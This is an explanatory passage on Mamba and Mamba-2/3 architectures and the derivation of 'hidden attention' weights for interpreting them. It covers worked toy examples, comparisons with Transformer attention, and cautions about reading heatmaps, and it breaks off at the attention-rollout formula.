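# Reading the channels and hidden attention weights of Mamba models

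## How a Mamba layer works and what counts as a channel

Mamba is a neural network architecture for sequences such as text, audio, DNA and, with some rearranging, images. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced it as an alternative to the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A Transformer compares every position of its input with every other, whereas a Mamba layer processes the sequence in order and carries a fixed amount of memory from each position to the next. Producing one more word therefore takes the same amount of computation after a million words as after ten.

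People who want to know how a Transformer used its input usually start with its table of attention weights, but a Mamba layer never computes one. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) showed in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* that a similar table can be derived from Mamba's equations for each internal channel. To interpret these tables, readers need to know what a channel is and what the rest of the layer does to it.

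Large language models of 2026 combine Mamba layers with attention layers. NVIDIA (2026) describes one such model, with 550 billion parameters, in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. IBM's Granite 4.0 consists mainly of Mamba-2 layers with an occasional Transformer layer, according to IBM's *Hybrid thinking*. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that the Nemotron 3 family has only "a select few" attention layers, so ordinary attention maps cover a small part of such a network.

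### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector of numbers called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that the layers update in turn. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back to it. After the last layer, a projection turns the vector at each position into a score for each possible next token.

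In a Transformer, the attention layers move information between positions. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at every position. For position i, it takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at every position j (in a language model, only those up to i) and divides by the square root of the key's dimension. A softmax then exponentiates these scores and divides by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. The output at i is the average of the values under those weights. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Researchers study these weights partly because the model computes them anyway, and partly because a row that sums to 1 is easy to read as the share each position contributes. They draw the weights as heatmaps and build explanation methods on them.

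### The Mamba-1 block

A Mamba model is a stack of identical blocks, each with a normalisation step and a residual connection around it. Transformers alternate attention with a separate feed-forward layer. Gu and Dao merged the two roles into one block and used two Mamba blocks to match the parameter count of one attention and feed-forward pair. A block in Mamba-1, the first version, works as follows.

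1. The input projection multiplies the residual vector at each position by two learned matrices and produces two longer vectors, x and z. Gu and Dao doubled the width in all their experiments, so a residual vector of 768 numbers gives 1,536 numbers in x and as many in z. Each entry of x is a channel.
2. A short causal convolution replaces each channel's value with a learned weighted sum of that channel's values at the last few positions, usually four. Every channel has its own convolution weights and nothing crosses from one channel to another.
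3. The SiLU activation multiplies each number by its own sigmoid. Large positive numbers come through almost unchanged and large negative ones end up close to zero.
4. The selective recurrence runs each channel through its own small memory. This is the part that gives Mamba its long reach.
5. The gate takes the second vector, z, applies a SiLU to it, and multiplies the recurrence's output by it, channel by channel. Where the gate is near zero, the channel contributes almost nothing at that position, whatever its memory holds.
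6. The output projection mixes all the channels back down to the residual width, and the block adds the result to the residual stream.

Only the convolution and the recurrence move information between positions. The projections and the gate work on one position at a time. An earlier token can therefore affect a later one only through steps 2 and 4, though steps 3, 5 and 6 determine how much of the effect survives.

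### The recurrence in one channel

The memory of channel d consists of N numbers, its state coordinates, and in Mamba-1 N is often 16. At position i, coordinate m of that memory follows the rule

$$h_{i,d,m} = \exp(\Delta_{i,d}\,A_{d,m})\,h_{i-1,d,m} + \Delta_{i,d}\,B_{i,m}\,x_{i,d}$$

and the channel's output is

$$y_{i,d} = \sum_{m=1}^{N} C_{i,m}\,h_{i,d,m} + D_d\,x_{i,d}.$$

The new state is the old state times a decay factor, plus the current input times Δ and B. The output is the sum of the state coordinates, each multiplied by its entry of C, plus a skip term. The skip term is the current input times a learned constant, and it bypasses the state.

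A has no subscript i because training fixes it, so it is the same for every text. Δ, B and C have an i because the layer computes them from the current input at each position, which is what "selective" means. B and C have no d because all channels in a layer share them, so every channel writes to its memory with the same B and reads from it with the same C. Two channels in the same Mamba-1 layer therefore differ in their inputs x, decay rates A, step sizes Δ and skip constants.

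The recurrence processes each channel separately, but the channels still affect one another because, as Ali and colleagues point out, the layer computes Δ, B and C from all of them together. A change in channel 7 at some position can alter B there, and so alter what channel 900 stores. The step sizes, Δ, are even more closely linked. Gu and Dao first had the layer reduce each token to a single number and use it for the Δ of every channel, reasoning that if a token is worth ignoring, all channels should ignore it. They then replaced the single number with several numbers, still only a small fraction of the channel count, which a second projection maps to one value per channel. Each channel adds its own learned offset, and a softplus function keeps the result positive.

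A is always negative, so the decay factor exp(ΔA) lies between 0 and 1. Δ appears in both terms of the rule, so it controls both the decay and the write. When Δ is large, the decay factor is close to 0 and the write term is large, so the channel erases most of its memory and stores the current token. A small Δ keeps the decay factor close to 1 and the write term close to 0, so the memory barely changes.

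As an example, suppose a channel has a single state coordinate, with A = −1 and B and C equal to 1. The first token has Δ = 1 and x = 2, which sets the state to 2. The second has Δ = 0.1 and x = 5. Its decay factor is about 0.905, so the state becomes 1.81 + 0.5 = 2.31. The second token adds only 0.5, even though its input is more than twice as large as the first. The third has Δ = 2 and x = 3. Its decay factor is about 0.135, which leaves 0.31 of the old state, and its input adds 6. The state is now about 6.31, nearly all of it from the third token. Tracking each token's share through these updates gives the hidden attention weight.

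A Mamba-1 channel cannot independently set how much old information it keeps and how much new information it writes, because one Δ controls both. B partly relaxes this constraint. For example, when Δ is large and B is near zero, the layer clears the memory and stores almost nothing new. C controls what the layer reads from memory, so it can leave stored information out of the output at one position and include it at the next. A small weight from an old token at one position is therefore weak evidence that the channel has lost the token.

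The decay rates also differ within a channel. Gu and Dao initialize A to −1, −2, −3 and so on across the state coordinates. If Δ stays at 0.01, a coordinate with A = −1 still holds 37% of its content after 100 tokens, while one with A = −16 holds about a ten-millionth. One channel can contain a long memory and several short ones. Decay rates vary between whole channels too, and *LongMamba* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2025) divides them into local and global channels.

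The released code computes the write term differently from the formula in the 2023 paper, which matters when computing weights from a trained model. The paper uses a rule from control theory, the zero-order hold, under which a coordinate with A = −1 would write with strength 1 − exp(−Δ). Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Mamba-3* that the implementations of both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 use plain Δ instead, and they derive this rule, previously a heuristic. The two strengths differ by half a percent at Δ = 0.01, but at Δ = 2 the code gives 2 and the 2023 formula gives 0.86, so the discrepancy is largest at the tokens that the channel stores most strongly. Ali and colleagues use the rule from the code.

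Gu and Dao tested how much it matters that Δ, B and C depend on the input. They used a toy task, Selective Copying, in which a model has to reproduce a few tokens that sit at random distances from each other among filler. Without a gate, a model using S4, an older recurrence whose Δ, B and C stay the same for every input, reached 18.3% accuracy. Replacing S4 with the selective recurrence raised that to 97.0%. In the full Mamba block, which includes a gate, S4 reached 56.4% and the selective recurrence reached 99.8%. The gate acts after the recurrence, one position at a time, so it doesn't affect what that layer's memory keeps, though people sometimes credit it with selection because it also depends on the input. The task is artificial, which limits how far the result can be generalized, but it clearly separates the effects of the two mechanisms.

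### Three things that papers call a channel or a dimension

Papers on Mamba use "channel", "dimension" and "hidden dimension" for three different objects, and mixing them up leads readers to misread heatmaps.

A residual-stream dimension is one entry of the vector that runs through the whole network. Every layer reads it and can add to it.

For hidden attention, a channel is one entry of the wider vector inside a single block, with its own memory and convolution. Channel 40 of one layer has no special connection to channel 40 of the next, or to residual dimension 40, because the input projection builds each channel from all the residual dimensions and the output projection spreads it back over all of them. Ye and colleagues call these "hidden state channels".

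A state coordinate is one of the N numbers in a single channel's memory. Each coordinate decays at its own rate and never mixes with the others in the recurrence. The coordinates are combined only in the channel's output, which is their sum weighted by C. One could draw a separate heatmap for each coordinate, but contributions with opposite signs can cancel in that sum.

### Heads in Mamba-2

*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) introduced Mamba-2, which groups the channels of a layer into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels. All the channels in a head share one step size and one value of A, which also applies to all N state coordinates. Each head therefore has a single scalar decay factor at each token, whereas Mamba-1 has one for every coordinate of every channel. In these terms, each Mamba-1 head contains one channel.

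Dao and Gu chose a scalar decay for speed, because it lets the layer do most of its computation as matrix multiplications, which current chips are built for. They report that their algorithm runs 2 to 8 times faster than the Mamba-1 implementation and allows a much larger N. In return, they accept a slight loss of expressive power. Many channels still share B and C. By default, all channels in a layer share one pair, while larger models divide the heads into a few groups, each with its own pair. Dao and Gu also tried other ways of sharing the parameters across heads, keeping parameter count and state size equal, and found that Mamba's original arrangement performed best.

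Within a Mamba-2 head, every channel applies the same weights to the past, and the channels differ only in the values they weight. A heatmap of the recurrence therefore describes a whole head, much as in a Transformer, and separate heatmaps for a head's 64 channels would be identical. In Mamba-1, each channel has its own weights and so its own heatmap.

The table compares a small Mamba-1 layer with the much larger Mamba-2 layers of *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. The Mamba-1 column assumes a residual width of 768 that doubles inside the block, and 16 state coordinates. The products in both columns are simple arithmetic.

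| Per layer | Mamba-1, width 768 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream dimensions | 768 | 8,192 |
| Channels | 1,536 | 16,384 (256 heads of 64) |
| State coordinates per channel | 16 | 128 |
| Numbers in the memory | 24,576 | 2,097,152 |
| Different decay factors at each token | 24,576 | 256 |
| Pairs of B and C | 1 | 8 |

The larger layer has 85 times as much memory and about a hundredth as many decay factors.

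Mamba-2 also computes Δ, B and C directly from the block's input, in parallel with x, whereas Mamba-1 computes them from x after the convolution. It adds a normalisation step between the gate and the output projection, because Dao and Gu found that larger models tended to become unstable without one. This step rescales the channels by a measure of their joint size, so each channel's final contribution depends on how large the others are at that position, even though the recurrence keeps them separate.

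Mamba-3 (Lahoti et al., 2026) changes the recurrence by adding a term for the previous token's input to the state update and making the state complex-valued. The two equations above hold for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 but would need reworking for Mamba-3.

### Images as sequences, and two tests for heatmaps

An image has no natural first and last element, so a vision model has to impose an order. It divides the image into a grid of square patches, turns each patch into an embedding and lists the patches, for example row by row. A 224 by 224 pixel image with 16 by 16 pixel patches gives 14 rows of 14, a sequence of 196 patches. Two patches side by side are neighbours in the sequence, but a patch and the one directly below it are 14 steps apart, and a recurrent layer's memory decays at every step in between.

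In a single pass, each patch also gets no information from the patches after it. Vision Mamba (Vim) therefore runs one recurrence forwards through the list and another backwards, and combines them. VMamba, another 2024 vision model, uses four passes, forwards and backwards along both the rows and the columns. Each pass has its own weights, so a heatmap for such a model has to merge several sets of weights. For Vim, Ali and colleagues add the matrices of the two directions.

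To classify an image, Vim adds a classification token to the sequence of image patches. The token starts as a learned vector that corresponds to no part of the image and takes in information from the patches as it passes through the layers. The classifier uses only the token's final vector, so an explanation heatmap is usually the classification token's row of a weight matrix, reshaped into the patch grid. Ali and colleagues averaged each patch's influence over a test set for versions of Vim with the token in the middle of the sequence and at one end. In both versions, patches near the token had more influence. High weights in a region of the heatmap may therefore partly reflect the token's position.

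Ali and colleagues scored their image heatmaps with two standard tests for explanations of vision models. One of them, a perturbation test, masks parts of the input in the heatmap's order of importance and measures how the model's output changes. If the heatmap is right, masking the highest-ranked patches first should quickly ruin the prediction, while masking the lowest-ranked first should leave it largely intact.

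A segmentation test makes a mask from the heatmap patches above some threshold and compares it with a hand-drawn outline of the object. A high score means that the heatmap covers the object, as people expect of a good explanation, although a model can also recognise an object by its surroundings, such as a boat by the water around it.

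## The hidden attention weight

A heatmap needs a number for every pair of positions, but the recurrence only passes a state from one position to the next. Ali and colleagues derive these numbers by substituting each state into the equation for the next, until the output depends only on the inputs. They posted this derivation in March 2024. A revised version, whose equations are the ones to use, appeared at the ACL conference in July 2025.

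### Unrolling the recurrence

Take a channel with a single state coordinate, so that the subscripts d and m can go, and write $a_i$ for the decay factor $\exp(\Delta_i A)$. The memory starts at zero. The first three states are then

$$h_1 = \Delta_1 B_1 x_1$$

$$h_2 = a_2\,\Delta_1 B_1 x_1 + \Delta_2 B_2 x_2$$

$$h_3 = a_3 a_2\,\Delta_1 B_1 x_1 + a_3\,\Delta_2 B_2 x_2 + \Delta_3 B_3 x_3.$$

Each input enters the memory once, at its own position, and every later position multiplies it by one more decay factor. The output at position i is the state times $C_i$. It is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs so far, $y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\,x_j$, with

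$$\alpha_{i,j} = C_i \left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} a_k\right) \Delta_j B_j.$$

This is the hidden attention weight for reading position i and position j. When j equals i, there are no decay factors to multiply, so their product is 1. When j comes after i, the weight is 0 because a later token cannot affect an earlier output. The weights form an L by L matrix with a row for each i and a column for each j, and the channel's whole output is this matrix times its input.

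For channel d with all N coordinates, the weight is a sum:

$$\alpha^{(d)}_{i,j} = \sum_{m=1}^{N} C_{i,m}\,\exp\!\left(A_{d,m}\sum_{k=j+1}^{i}\Delta_{k,d}\right)\Delta_{j,d}\,B_{j,m}.$$

The product of decay factors has become a single exponential because A is the same at every position. The number of tokens between j and i therefore matters only through the total of their step sizes. For example, a hundred tokens with Δ = 0.01 reduce the memory exactly as much as one token with Δ = 1.

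A belongs inside the exponential, but in the 2024 version, Ali and colleagues move it outside while simplifying a correct formula. With A = −1 and step sizes that total 3.5, the misprinted history term is about −33, while the correct one is 0.030. Code based on the misprint would produce weights that grow in magnitude with distance.

The derivation is exact. With the Δ, B and C that the layer computed for a given text, multiplying the matrix by x gives the same output as the recurrence, apart from the skip term. A different text gives a different matrix, so the matrix from one run is not enough to predict what happens when the text changes.

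### A channel with three tokens

For example, a made-up channel might have one state coordinate, with A = −1 and B and C equal to 1 at every step. Its step sizes are 1, 3 and 0.5, and its inputs are 1, 0 and 1.

| Reading position | Weight on token 1 (x = 1) | Weight on token 2 (x = 0) | Weight on token 3 (x = 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 3 | 0 | 0.050 |
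| 3 | 0.030 | 1.820 | 0.5 | 0.530 |

The diagonal entries are the step sizes, because B and C are 1 and nothing has decayed yet. The 0.050 is exp(−3), and the 0.030 is exp(−3.5).

In the third row, token 2 has by far the largest weight. Its input is zero, so it adds nothing to the output, which consists of 0.030 from token 1 and 0.5 from token 3. A heatmap of this row would highlight the one token that contributes nothing. The weight is the factor that multiplies the input, so a reader who wants a token's contribution needs the input as well. (Token 2 is not irrelevant either, since its large step size is the reason token 1's weight is so small.)

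In row 3 of the table, the weights on tokens 1 and 2 are the weights from row 2 multiplied by 0.607, the decay factor of token 3. With a single state coordinate, position 3 cannot read more of token 1 without also reading more of token 2, because both are stored in the same number. A channel with 16 coordinates has 16 such sets of weights on past tokens, which decay at different rates, and C mixes them differently at each position.

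Dao and Gu prove the general result that every block of the matrix on or below the diagonal has rank at most N. A block's rank is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the last 500 positions receive information from the first 500 through N numbers, so with N = 16, at most 16 of the 500 rows in the block that connects them are linearly independent. Softmax attention has no fixed-size memory that would impose this limit.

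*RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) ranks the mechanisms differently. In its example, softmax attention has rank 256, linear attention (which drops the softmax) has rank 64, and Mamba falls in between, at 64 times the rank of its decay mask. The Mamba figure is only an upper bound, from a general lemma about elementwise products. For a single pass in one direction, Dao and Gu's theorem gives a tighter bound of N, which is 64 in this example. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence that a Mamba channel can form richer patterns than linear attention of the same size.

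### Query, key and history

Ali and colleagues split the weight into parts that resemble those of a Transformer. $C_i$ depends on the reading position i and acts like a query, while $\Delta_j B_j$ depends on the position j being read and acts like a key. The exponential between them, which they call $\tilde H_{i,j}$, depends on every token after j up to i. The weight is the dot product of the query and the key, with each coordinate first shrunk by its own factor in $\tilde H_{i,j}$.

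In the paper's compact version of this product, Ali and colleagues replace softplus, the function that keeps Δ positive, with ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Tokens with a negative score therefore drop out of the formula, neither writing to the memory nor making it decay. This simplification helps with intuition but can make a calculation badly wrong. For example, a score of about −4.6 gives a step size of 0.01 with softplus but exactly zero with ReLU. A hundred such tokens would leave the memory untouched in the simplified formula, but in the real channel they would shrink a coordinate with A = −1 to 37% of its value. The exact formula takes no more computation, so there is little reason to use the ReLU form on a trained model.

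A task with a known solution gives some support to the query and key reading. In multi-query associative recall, a model reads a list of key-value pairs and must later produce the value paired with a given key. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) compares the implicit attention maps of trained Mamba models with the ideal map of a theoretical model that compresses nothing, and finds a close match across several model sizes. The convolution before the recurrence contributes by shifting the keys one place to the right while leaving the values where they are, so that B at a value's position encodes the preceding key and x holds the value. A later query matches that B and retrieves the value. This shows that the weights can reveal a mechanism, but it doesn't establish that they usually do, because ordinary text has no ideal map to compare with.

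Ali and colleagues suggest that the history factor may let Mamba use continuous context more efficiently than attention. They support this with a proof about a counting problem, in which a model reads zeros and ones and has to output the length of the current run of ones. A recurrent channel can add one to its count when it reads a 1 and erase the count when it reads a 0. The attention head in the proof has no information about token order, so at the last position it gives the same answer for 0, 1, 1 and for 1, 0, 1, where the correct counts are 2 and 1.

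The proof assumes that attention has no token positions, though practical Transformers supply them. It uses a recurrence that can set its decay to exactly 0, which exp(ΔA) only approaches. As printed, this recurrence adds up all the ones and never resets, but letting the decay equal the current digit fixes this. The theorem also states that one Mamba channel can express everything an attention head can, but the proof of that direction removes the softmax from the head. The more modest claim in an appendix, that the layer is "not strictly less expressive" than softmax attention, seems safer to quote.

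### Thousands of matrices, few of them independent

The state coordinates don't mix before the output, so each channel's matrix is a sum of N inner matrices. Ali and colleagues compare Vision Mamba's smallest model, which has 384 channels per layer, with DeiT-Tiny, a vision Transformer of similar size with 3 heads per layer. Vision Mamba has 128 channels for every head in DeiT-Tiny, and so 128N inner matrices for every attention matrix, which they round to 100N. With N = 16, a Vision Mamba layer has 6,144 inner matrices and a DeiT-Tiny layer has 3 attention matrices, a ratio of 2,048.

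This count overstates how much there is to look at. The model uses only the 384 sums, and these are closely related. The channels share B and C, so their weights differ only through A and Δ.

For coordinate m, every channel's inner matrix has the same product $C_{i,m}B_{j,m}$ multiplied by a step size and an exponential, both of which are always positive. The entry at a given pair of positions therefore has the same sign in all 384 channels, and only its size varies. The final weight can still differ in sign between channels, because they scale the 16 coordinates differently before summing them, but their step sizes are also linked.

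Two channels with similar decay rates and step sizes therefore have nearly identical heatmaps, even if their inputs x, and hence the information they carry, have nothing in common. The number of clearly different patterns in a trained layer has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the number of matrices. Averaging the matrices into one heatmap does not combine thousands of independent observations.

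### How the weights differ from softmax attention

Unlike softmax weights, which are positive, hidden attention weights can have either sign, because B and C come from linear projections. A negative weight on a negative input raises the channel's output, so a reader needs the signs of both the weight and the input to know whether a token raised or lowered the output. A heatmap of absolute values doesn't show the sign of the weight.

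The rows don't always sum to 1 either. In the toy channel, they sum to 1, 3.05 and 2.35. In a Transformer, a weight of 0.5 means that a token supplies half of the average, but in a Mamba row it could be most of the row or a tiny part of it. Comparing weights across rows or channels is even riskier, because they have no common scale.

Normalisation also makes the tokens in a softmax row compete, so a new token with a high score lowers every other token's share. The weights must sum to one even when no token is useful to the head, whereas the weights in a Mamba row can all be close to zero. Dao and Gu mention one problem that researchers have traced to the softmax, the "attention sink", in which a head puts much of its weight on a token that has little to do with the content.

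Mamba has decay over time instead of competition within a row. In a Transformer, the tokens between j and i affect the weight only through the softmax denominator, and a much later position can still give the first token a high weight. In Mamba, each token in between multiplies the memory by a factor below 1, and no later token can undo this. In the toy channel, token 2 cuts token 1 to 5%, and every later row starts from that 5%. A larger C can amplify what remains, but it also amplifies everything else in the same coordinate.

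The matrix also leaves out the skip term, which adds the constant $D_d$ to each diagonal entry. With a constant of 1, the toy channel's third row would become 0.030, 1.820 and 1.5, and its output would become 1.530. Comparisons of how much a channel relies on the current token and on earlier ones should include the skip term, because they can be badly wrong without it. The matrix also covers only the computation after the convolution and before the gate, so "token 1" here is already a blend of a few neighbouring tokens.

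### Layers with fixed parameters

One can unroll older state-space layers such as S4 in the same way, but the result is less informative. With Δ, B and C fixed, every decay factor is the same number a, and the weight reduces to

$$\alpha_{i,j} = C\,a^{\,i-j}\,\Delta B.$$

The weight depends only on the distance between the positions, so the matrix has the same value all along each diagonal and is the same for every input. This makes the layer a convolution with a long filter. If the toy channel had a step size of 1 at every token, its rows would be (1), (0.368, 1) and (0.135, 0.368, 1) for any text. A heatmap of such a layer therefore shows only the result of training and gives no information about how the layer handled a particular sentence.

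Ali and colleagues use this to classify layers. S4, DSS and S5 mix positions in a fixed pattern. GSS and Hyena do this too, then multiply the result at each position by a factor that depends on the input there. In Mamba's recurrence, as in softmax attention, the mixing itself depends on the input. Ali and colleagues hypothesise that input-dependent mixing is crucial for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They base this on other researchers' findings that Mamba was the first state-space model to match Transformers at in-context learning. They didn't test the link directly, and Mamba also differs from its predecessors in other ways.

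### The Mamba-2 form

In Mamba-2, all N coordinates of a head decay at the same rate, so the exponential comes out of the sum:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \exp\!\left(A\sum_{k=j+1}^{i}\Delta_k\right)\Delta_j\,(C_i \cdot B_j).$$

In Mamba-2, the weight is a product of three numbers: how much of the memory remains from token j, how strongly the head wrote token j, and how well the query at i matches the key at j. In Mamba-1, the decay and the match can't be separated into two factors, because each coordinate decays at its own rate. Dao and Gu write the Mamba-2 computation as $(L \circ CB^{\top})X$, where L is a table of decays, not the sequence length, and ∘ multiplies two tables entry by entry. If every decay equals 1, the formula becomes linear attention with a causal mask.

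Dao and Gu leave Δ out of this formula because they treat it as part of B, as Lahoti and colleagues point out in a footnote. Someone who copies the formula into code but uses the unscaled B would compute the toy channel's third row as 0.030, 0.607 and 1, and would rank token 3 above token 2 when the true order is the reverse. Dao and Gu also use i for the position read from and j for the position that reads.

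The sign of a Mamba-2 weight depends only on the match between $C_i$ and $B_j$, since the other two numbers are positive. Heads that share B and C therefore have the same pattern of positive and negative weights. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, 32 heads share each pattern. Their heatmaps differ only because the heads have different step sizes and decay rates.

Because the factors separate, researchers can drop one and see what changes. Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues at NVIDIA did this in *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) with a vision-language model, a language model that also takes in video. The model has 28 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers. Long videos produce thousands of visual tokens, and they wanted to keep only the quarter most relevant to the user's question. In the Mamba layers, they scored each visual token by the size of its weight, either with or without the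 decay factor.

Scoring tokens by the full weight worked much worse than leaving out the decay. Without any reduction, the model averaged 62.0% on three video benchmarks. When Jiang and colleagues selected tokens at the attention layers and at one or two Mamba layers between them, scoring by the full weight lowered that average by 7.7 to 8.1 points, while scoring without the decay lowered it by at most 0.5. The gap between the two methods shrank to 1.4 points when every layer was used for selection. Heatmaps of two layers may explain the difference, since they show nearly all the weight on the last visual tokens when the decay is included, but spread over the whole video when it is left out.

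The full weight still correctly describes what those layers read at that moment. But the experiment undermines the common inference that a token with a tiny weight is irrelevant. An early frame that matches the question well may have faded in one head while another layer can still use it.

### Mamba-3

Mamba-3 changes the recurrence, but its output is still a matrix times its input, and Lahoti and colleagues give the matrix. Each token now enters the memory in two instalments, one at its own position and one at the next. A number λ between 0 and 1, which the layer computes from the input, sets the split. After simplification, the Δ_j in the Mamba-2 weight becomes

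$$\lambda_j\Delta_j + (1-\lambda_{j+1})\,\Delta_{j+1}$$

for every reading position after j, and $\lambda_j\Delta_j$ on the diagonal. With λ = 1 throughout, this is Mamba-2 again. With λ = ½, the toy channel's third row changes from 0.030, 1.820 and 0.5 to 0.060, 1.061 and 0.25. Token 1's weight doubles because token 2 has a large step size, so the strength with which the head stores a token now depends partly on the token after it.

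Mamba-3 also rotates the memory at each step, by angles that depend on the input. The match between a query and a key then depends on all the rotations between them, so intervening tokens can flip the sign of a weight, which they can't do in Mamba-2. Lahoti and colleagues illustrate this with the task of tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each 1 rotates the memory by half a circle, which changes the sign of the weight on anything stored earlier.

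Other changes affect the number of different matrices. In Mamba-3, A depends on the input, so the exponent is a sum of products $\Delta_k A_k$. Each head adds its own learned offsets to B and C, so heads no longer share one pattern of signs. In an optional variant, each head has R inputs and R outputs. Lahoti and colleagues show that this is equivalent to R² ordinary recurrences. They use R = 4, which gives each head 16 matrices.

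The Mamba-3 paper derives the matrix to make training fast. Ali and colleagues developed their explanation methods before Mamba-3 and tested them on Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. Drawing a Mamba-3 heatmap now takes only algebra, but the evidence about how well the older heatmaps explain a model may not apply to Mamba-3.

### What the weights cost to compute

A Mamba layer is fast because it avoids building this matrix. Its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the number of weights grows with the square of the length. Ali and colleagues list this quadratic growth among the limitations of their method. For a layer with 1,536 channels and a text of 2,000 tokens, there are about 3 billion entries on and below the diagonal, which take up about 12 gigabytes at four bytes each. For an image of 196 patches and a classification token, the full matrices of a 384-channel layer have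 only about 15 million entries.

Most explanations need only one row per channel, either the classification token's row for an image or the last token's row for a language model's next word. Multiplying out the decay factors separately for each entry takes on the order of DL²N operations per layer, where D is the number of channels. Ali and colleagues reduce this to DLN by working backwards from the reading position, so each product is the previous one multiplied by one more factor. The row for the 2,000-token text has about 3 million entries across all channels. Processing one layer at a time keeps memory use at DL numbers, however many layers the model has.

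For Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, another method takes just as little compute and also gives individual entries. It only requires storing a running total of Δ for each channel. Because the exponent is A times a sum of step sizes, the decay between any two positions can be computed from the difference between their totals, without visiting the tokens in between.

Mamba-2 builds small parts of the hidden attention matrix when it processes a text in parallel, as in training. Its algorithm cuts the text into chunks, uses the attention-like form within each chunk and passes a state from one chunk to the next. The blocks along the diagonal therefore exist briefly on the chip, but the long-range weights, often the ones a reader wants to see, need a separate calculation.

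## From thousands of weight matrices to one picture

A Vision Mamba model with 24 layers, 384 channels per layer and two scan directions produces 18,432 weight matrices for a single image. Published figures show either a few of these matrices or one heatmap that combines them all. Both depend on choices about how to scale, select and combine the weights, and a different choice can change which tokens look important.

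### Drawing one matrix

Ali and colleagues plot the absolute values of the weights, which hides their signs. Using one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones would show the signs.

They then apply min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest value from every entry and divides by the range, so the entries run from 0 to 1. One large weight can make all the others look like zero. In the toy channel from the previous section, the largest weight is 3, so the third row changes from 0.030, 1.820 and 0.5 to 0.010, 0.607 and 0.167. Token 1's square would look black, although token 1 supplied about 6% of the output at that position.

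A logarithmic scale makes small weights visible, because the step from 0.001 to 0.01 covers as much of the colour range as the step from 0.1 to 1. It also makes differences among large weights harder to see, and it needs a lower cut-off because zero has no logarithm. A channel whose distant weights are a thousandth of its near ones looks local on a linear scale but long-range on a logarithmic one.

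For side-by-side figures, Ali and colleagues applied a softmax to each row of the Transformer's scores but used min-max scaling for Mamba. Each Transformer row therefore sums to 1, while a Mamba row can look completely dark because another row contains a large weight. Readers can therefore compare the shapes in the two pictures, but not their brightness.

The same figures show only the first 64 tokens. For a text, cropping doesn't change the weights that remain, because later tokens can't affect them, but it hides every dependence longer than 63 tokens. For an image of 14 rows of 14 patches, the first 64 tokens cover about four and a half rows, so the figure doesn't show how the bottom of the image relates to the top.

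Ali and colleagues don't explain how they picked the channels in their figures. The example notebook released with their code plots channels 30, 31 and 32 of one layer, with a separate panel for each scan direction. It computes scaled weights using one minimum and maximum for all the layer's channels, but plots the unscaled absolute values. By default, the plotting library fits the colour scale to each panel's own range, so the brightest colour stands for a different weight in each panel. These three channels, out of several hundred, may also not be typical of the layer.

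### Patterns in the matrices

The figures compare the smallest Vision Mamba with DeiT-Tiny on ImageNet images, and a 130-million-parameter Mamba language model with Pythia-160M, a Transformer trained on the same text collection. They show layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each network. In both architectures, weight on distant tokens appears mainly in the deeper layers, while more of the weight in earlier layers lies along the diagonal, on the current token and its neighbours.

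The vision matrices also contain bands parallel to the diagonal, spaced by the width of the image in patches. A band at that distance means patches draw on the ones directly above them. Weights that only faded with distance wouldn't produce bands. The model receives the patches as a plain list, so the bands are fairly good evidence that the weights reflect the two-dimensional layout.

Some columns have a diffuse spread of weight instead of a bright entry on the diagonal. Ali and colleagues interpret this as focus on particular parts of the input, but they add that these columns have little activity before normalisation. Normalisation therefore creates much of the visible pattern in these columns. They also compare the matrices with those of Transformers only by eye, and report no measure of how similar they are.

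In their averages for the first layer and the last two, patches near the classification token had more influence on it. For one version of the model, the token comes last according to the text but first according to the caption. They suggest that a classification token without a place in the sequence might work better. The averages are a useful baseline for reading heatmaps, because a bright area that also appears in the average map is weak evidence about the image at hand.

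### Averaging over channels and scan directions

A mean over channels can hide a strong effect. Suppose an earlier token has a weight of +1 at a later position in one channel and −1 in another. The mean is 0, so the heatmap shows no connection. If the token's input is 1 in both channels, it contributes +1 and −1 to their outputs. The output projection may multiply the first by 1 and the second by −1, in which case the token adds 2 to the residual stream at the later position.

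Taking absolute values first gives a mean of 1 and keeps the connection visible. But if the output projection multiplies both channels by 1, their outputs cancel, and the heatmap shows a connection that has no effect. Averages of weights, signed or not, omit the output projection, so they can't show whether the outputs cancel. They also count a channel fully even when its gate is near zero. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2025) extends the weights to include most parts of the block.

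Summing scan directions loses less information in Vision Mamba than in VMamba. Vision Mamba's forward pass has weights on and below the diagonal, and its backward pass has weights on and above it, so the two overlap only on the diagonal. Each diagonal entry, a patch's weight on itself, is therefore the sum of two weights and can look stronger than it is in either pass. The two halves of the matrix also come from different parameters, so one can look brighter because its weights have a larger scale. In VMamba, which has four passes, every pair of different patches gets one weight from a row-wise pass and one from a column-wise pass, and these can cancel.

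### Rollout across layers

A single layer's weights don't trace a patch's influence through the network, because later layers read vectors that earlier ones have already mixed. Ali and colleagues adapt attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced for Transformers in 2020. For a model with Λ layers and D channels per layer, they compute

$$\tilde\alpha^{\lambda} = I + \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\alpha^{\lambda,d}, \qquad \rho = \tilde\alpha^{\Lambda}\,\tilde\alpha^{\Lambda-1}\cdots\tilde\alpha^{1}.$$

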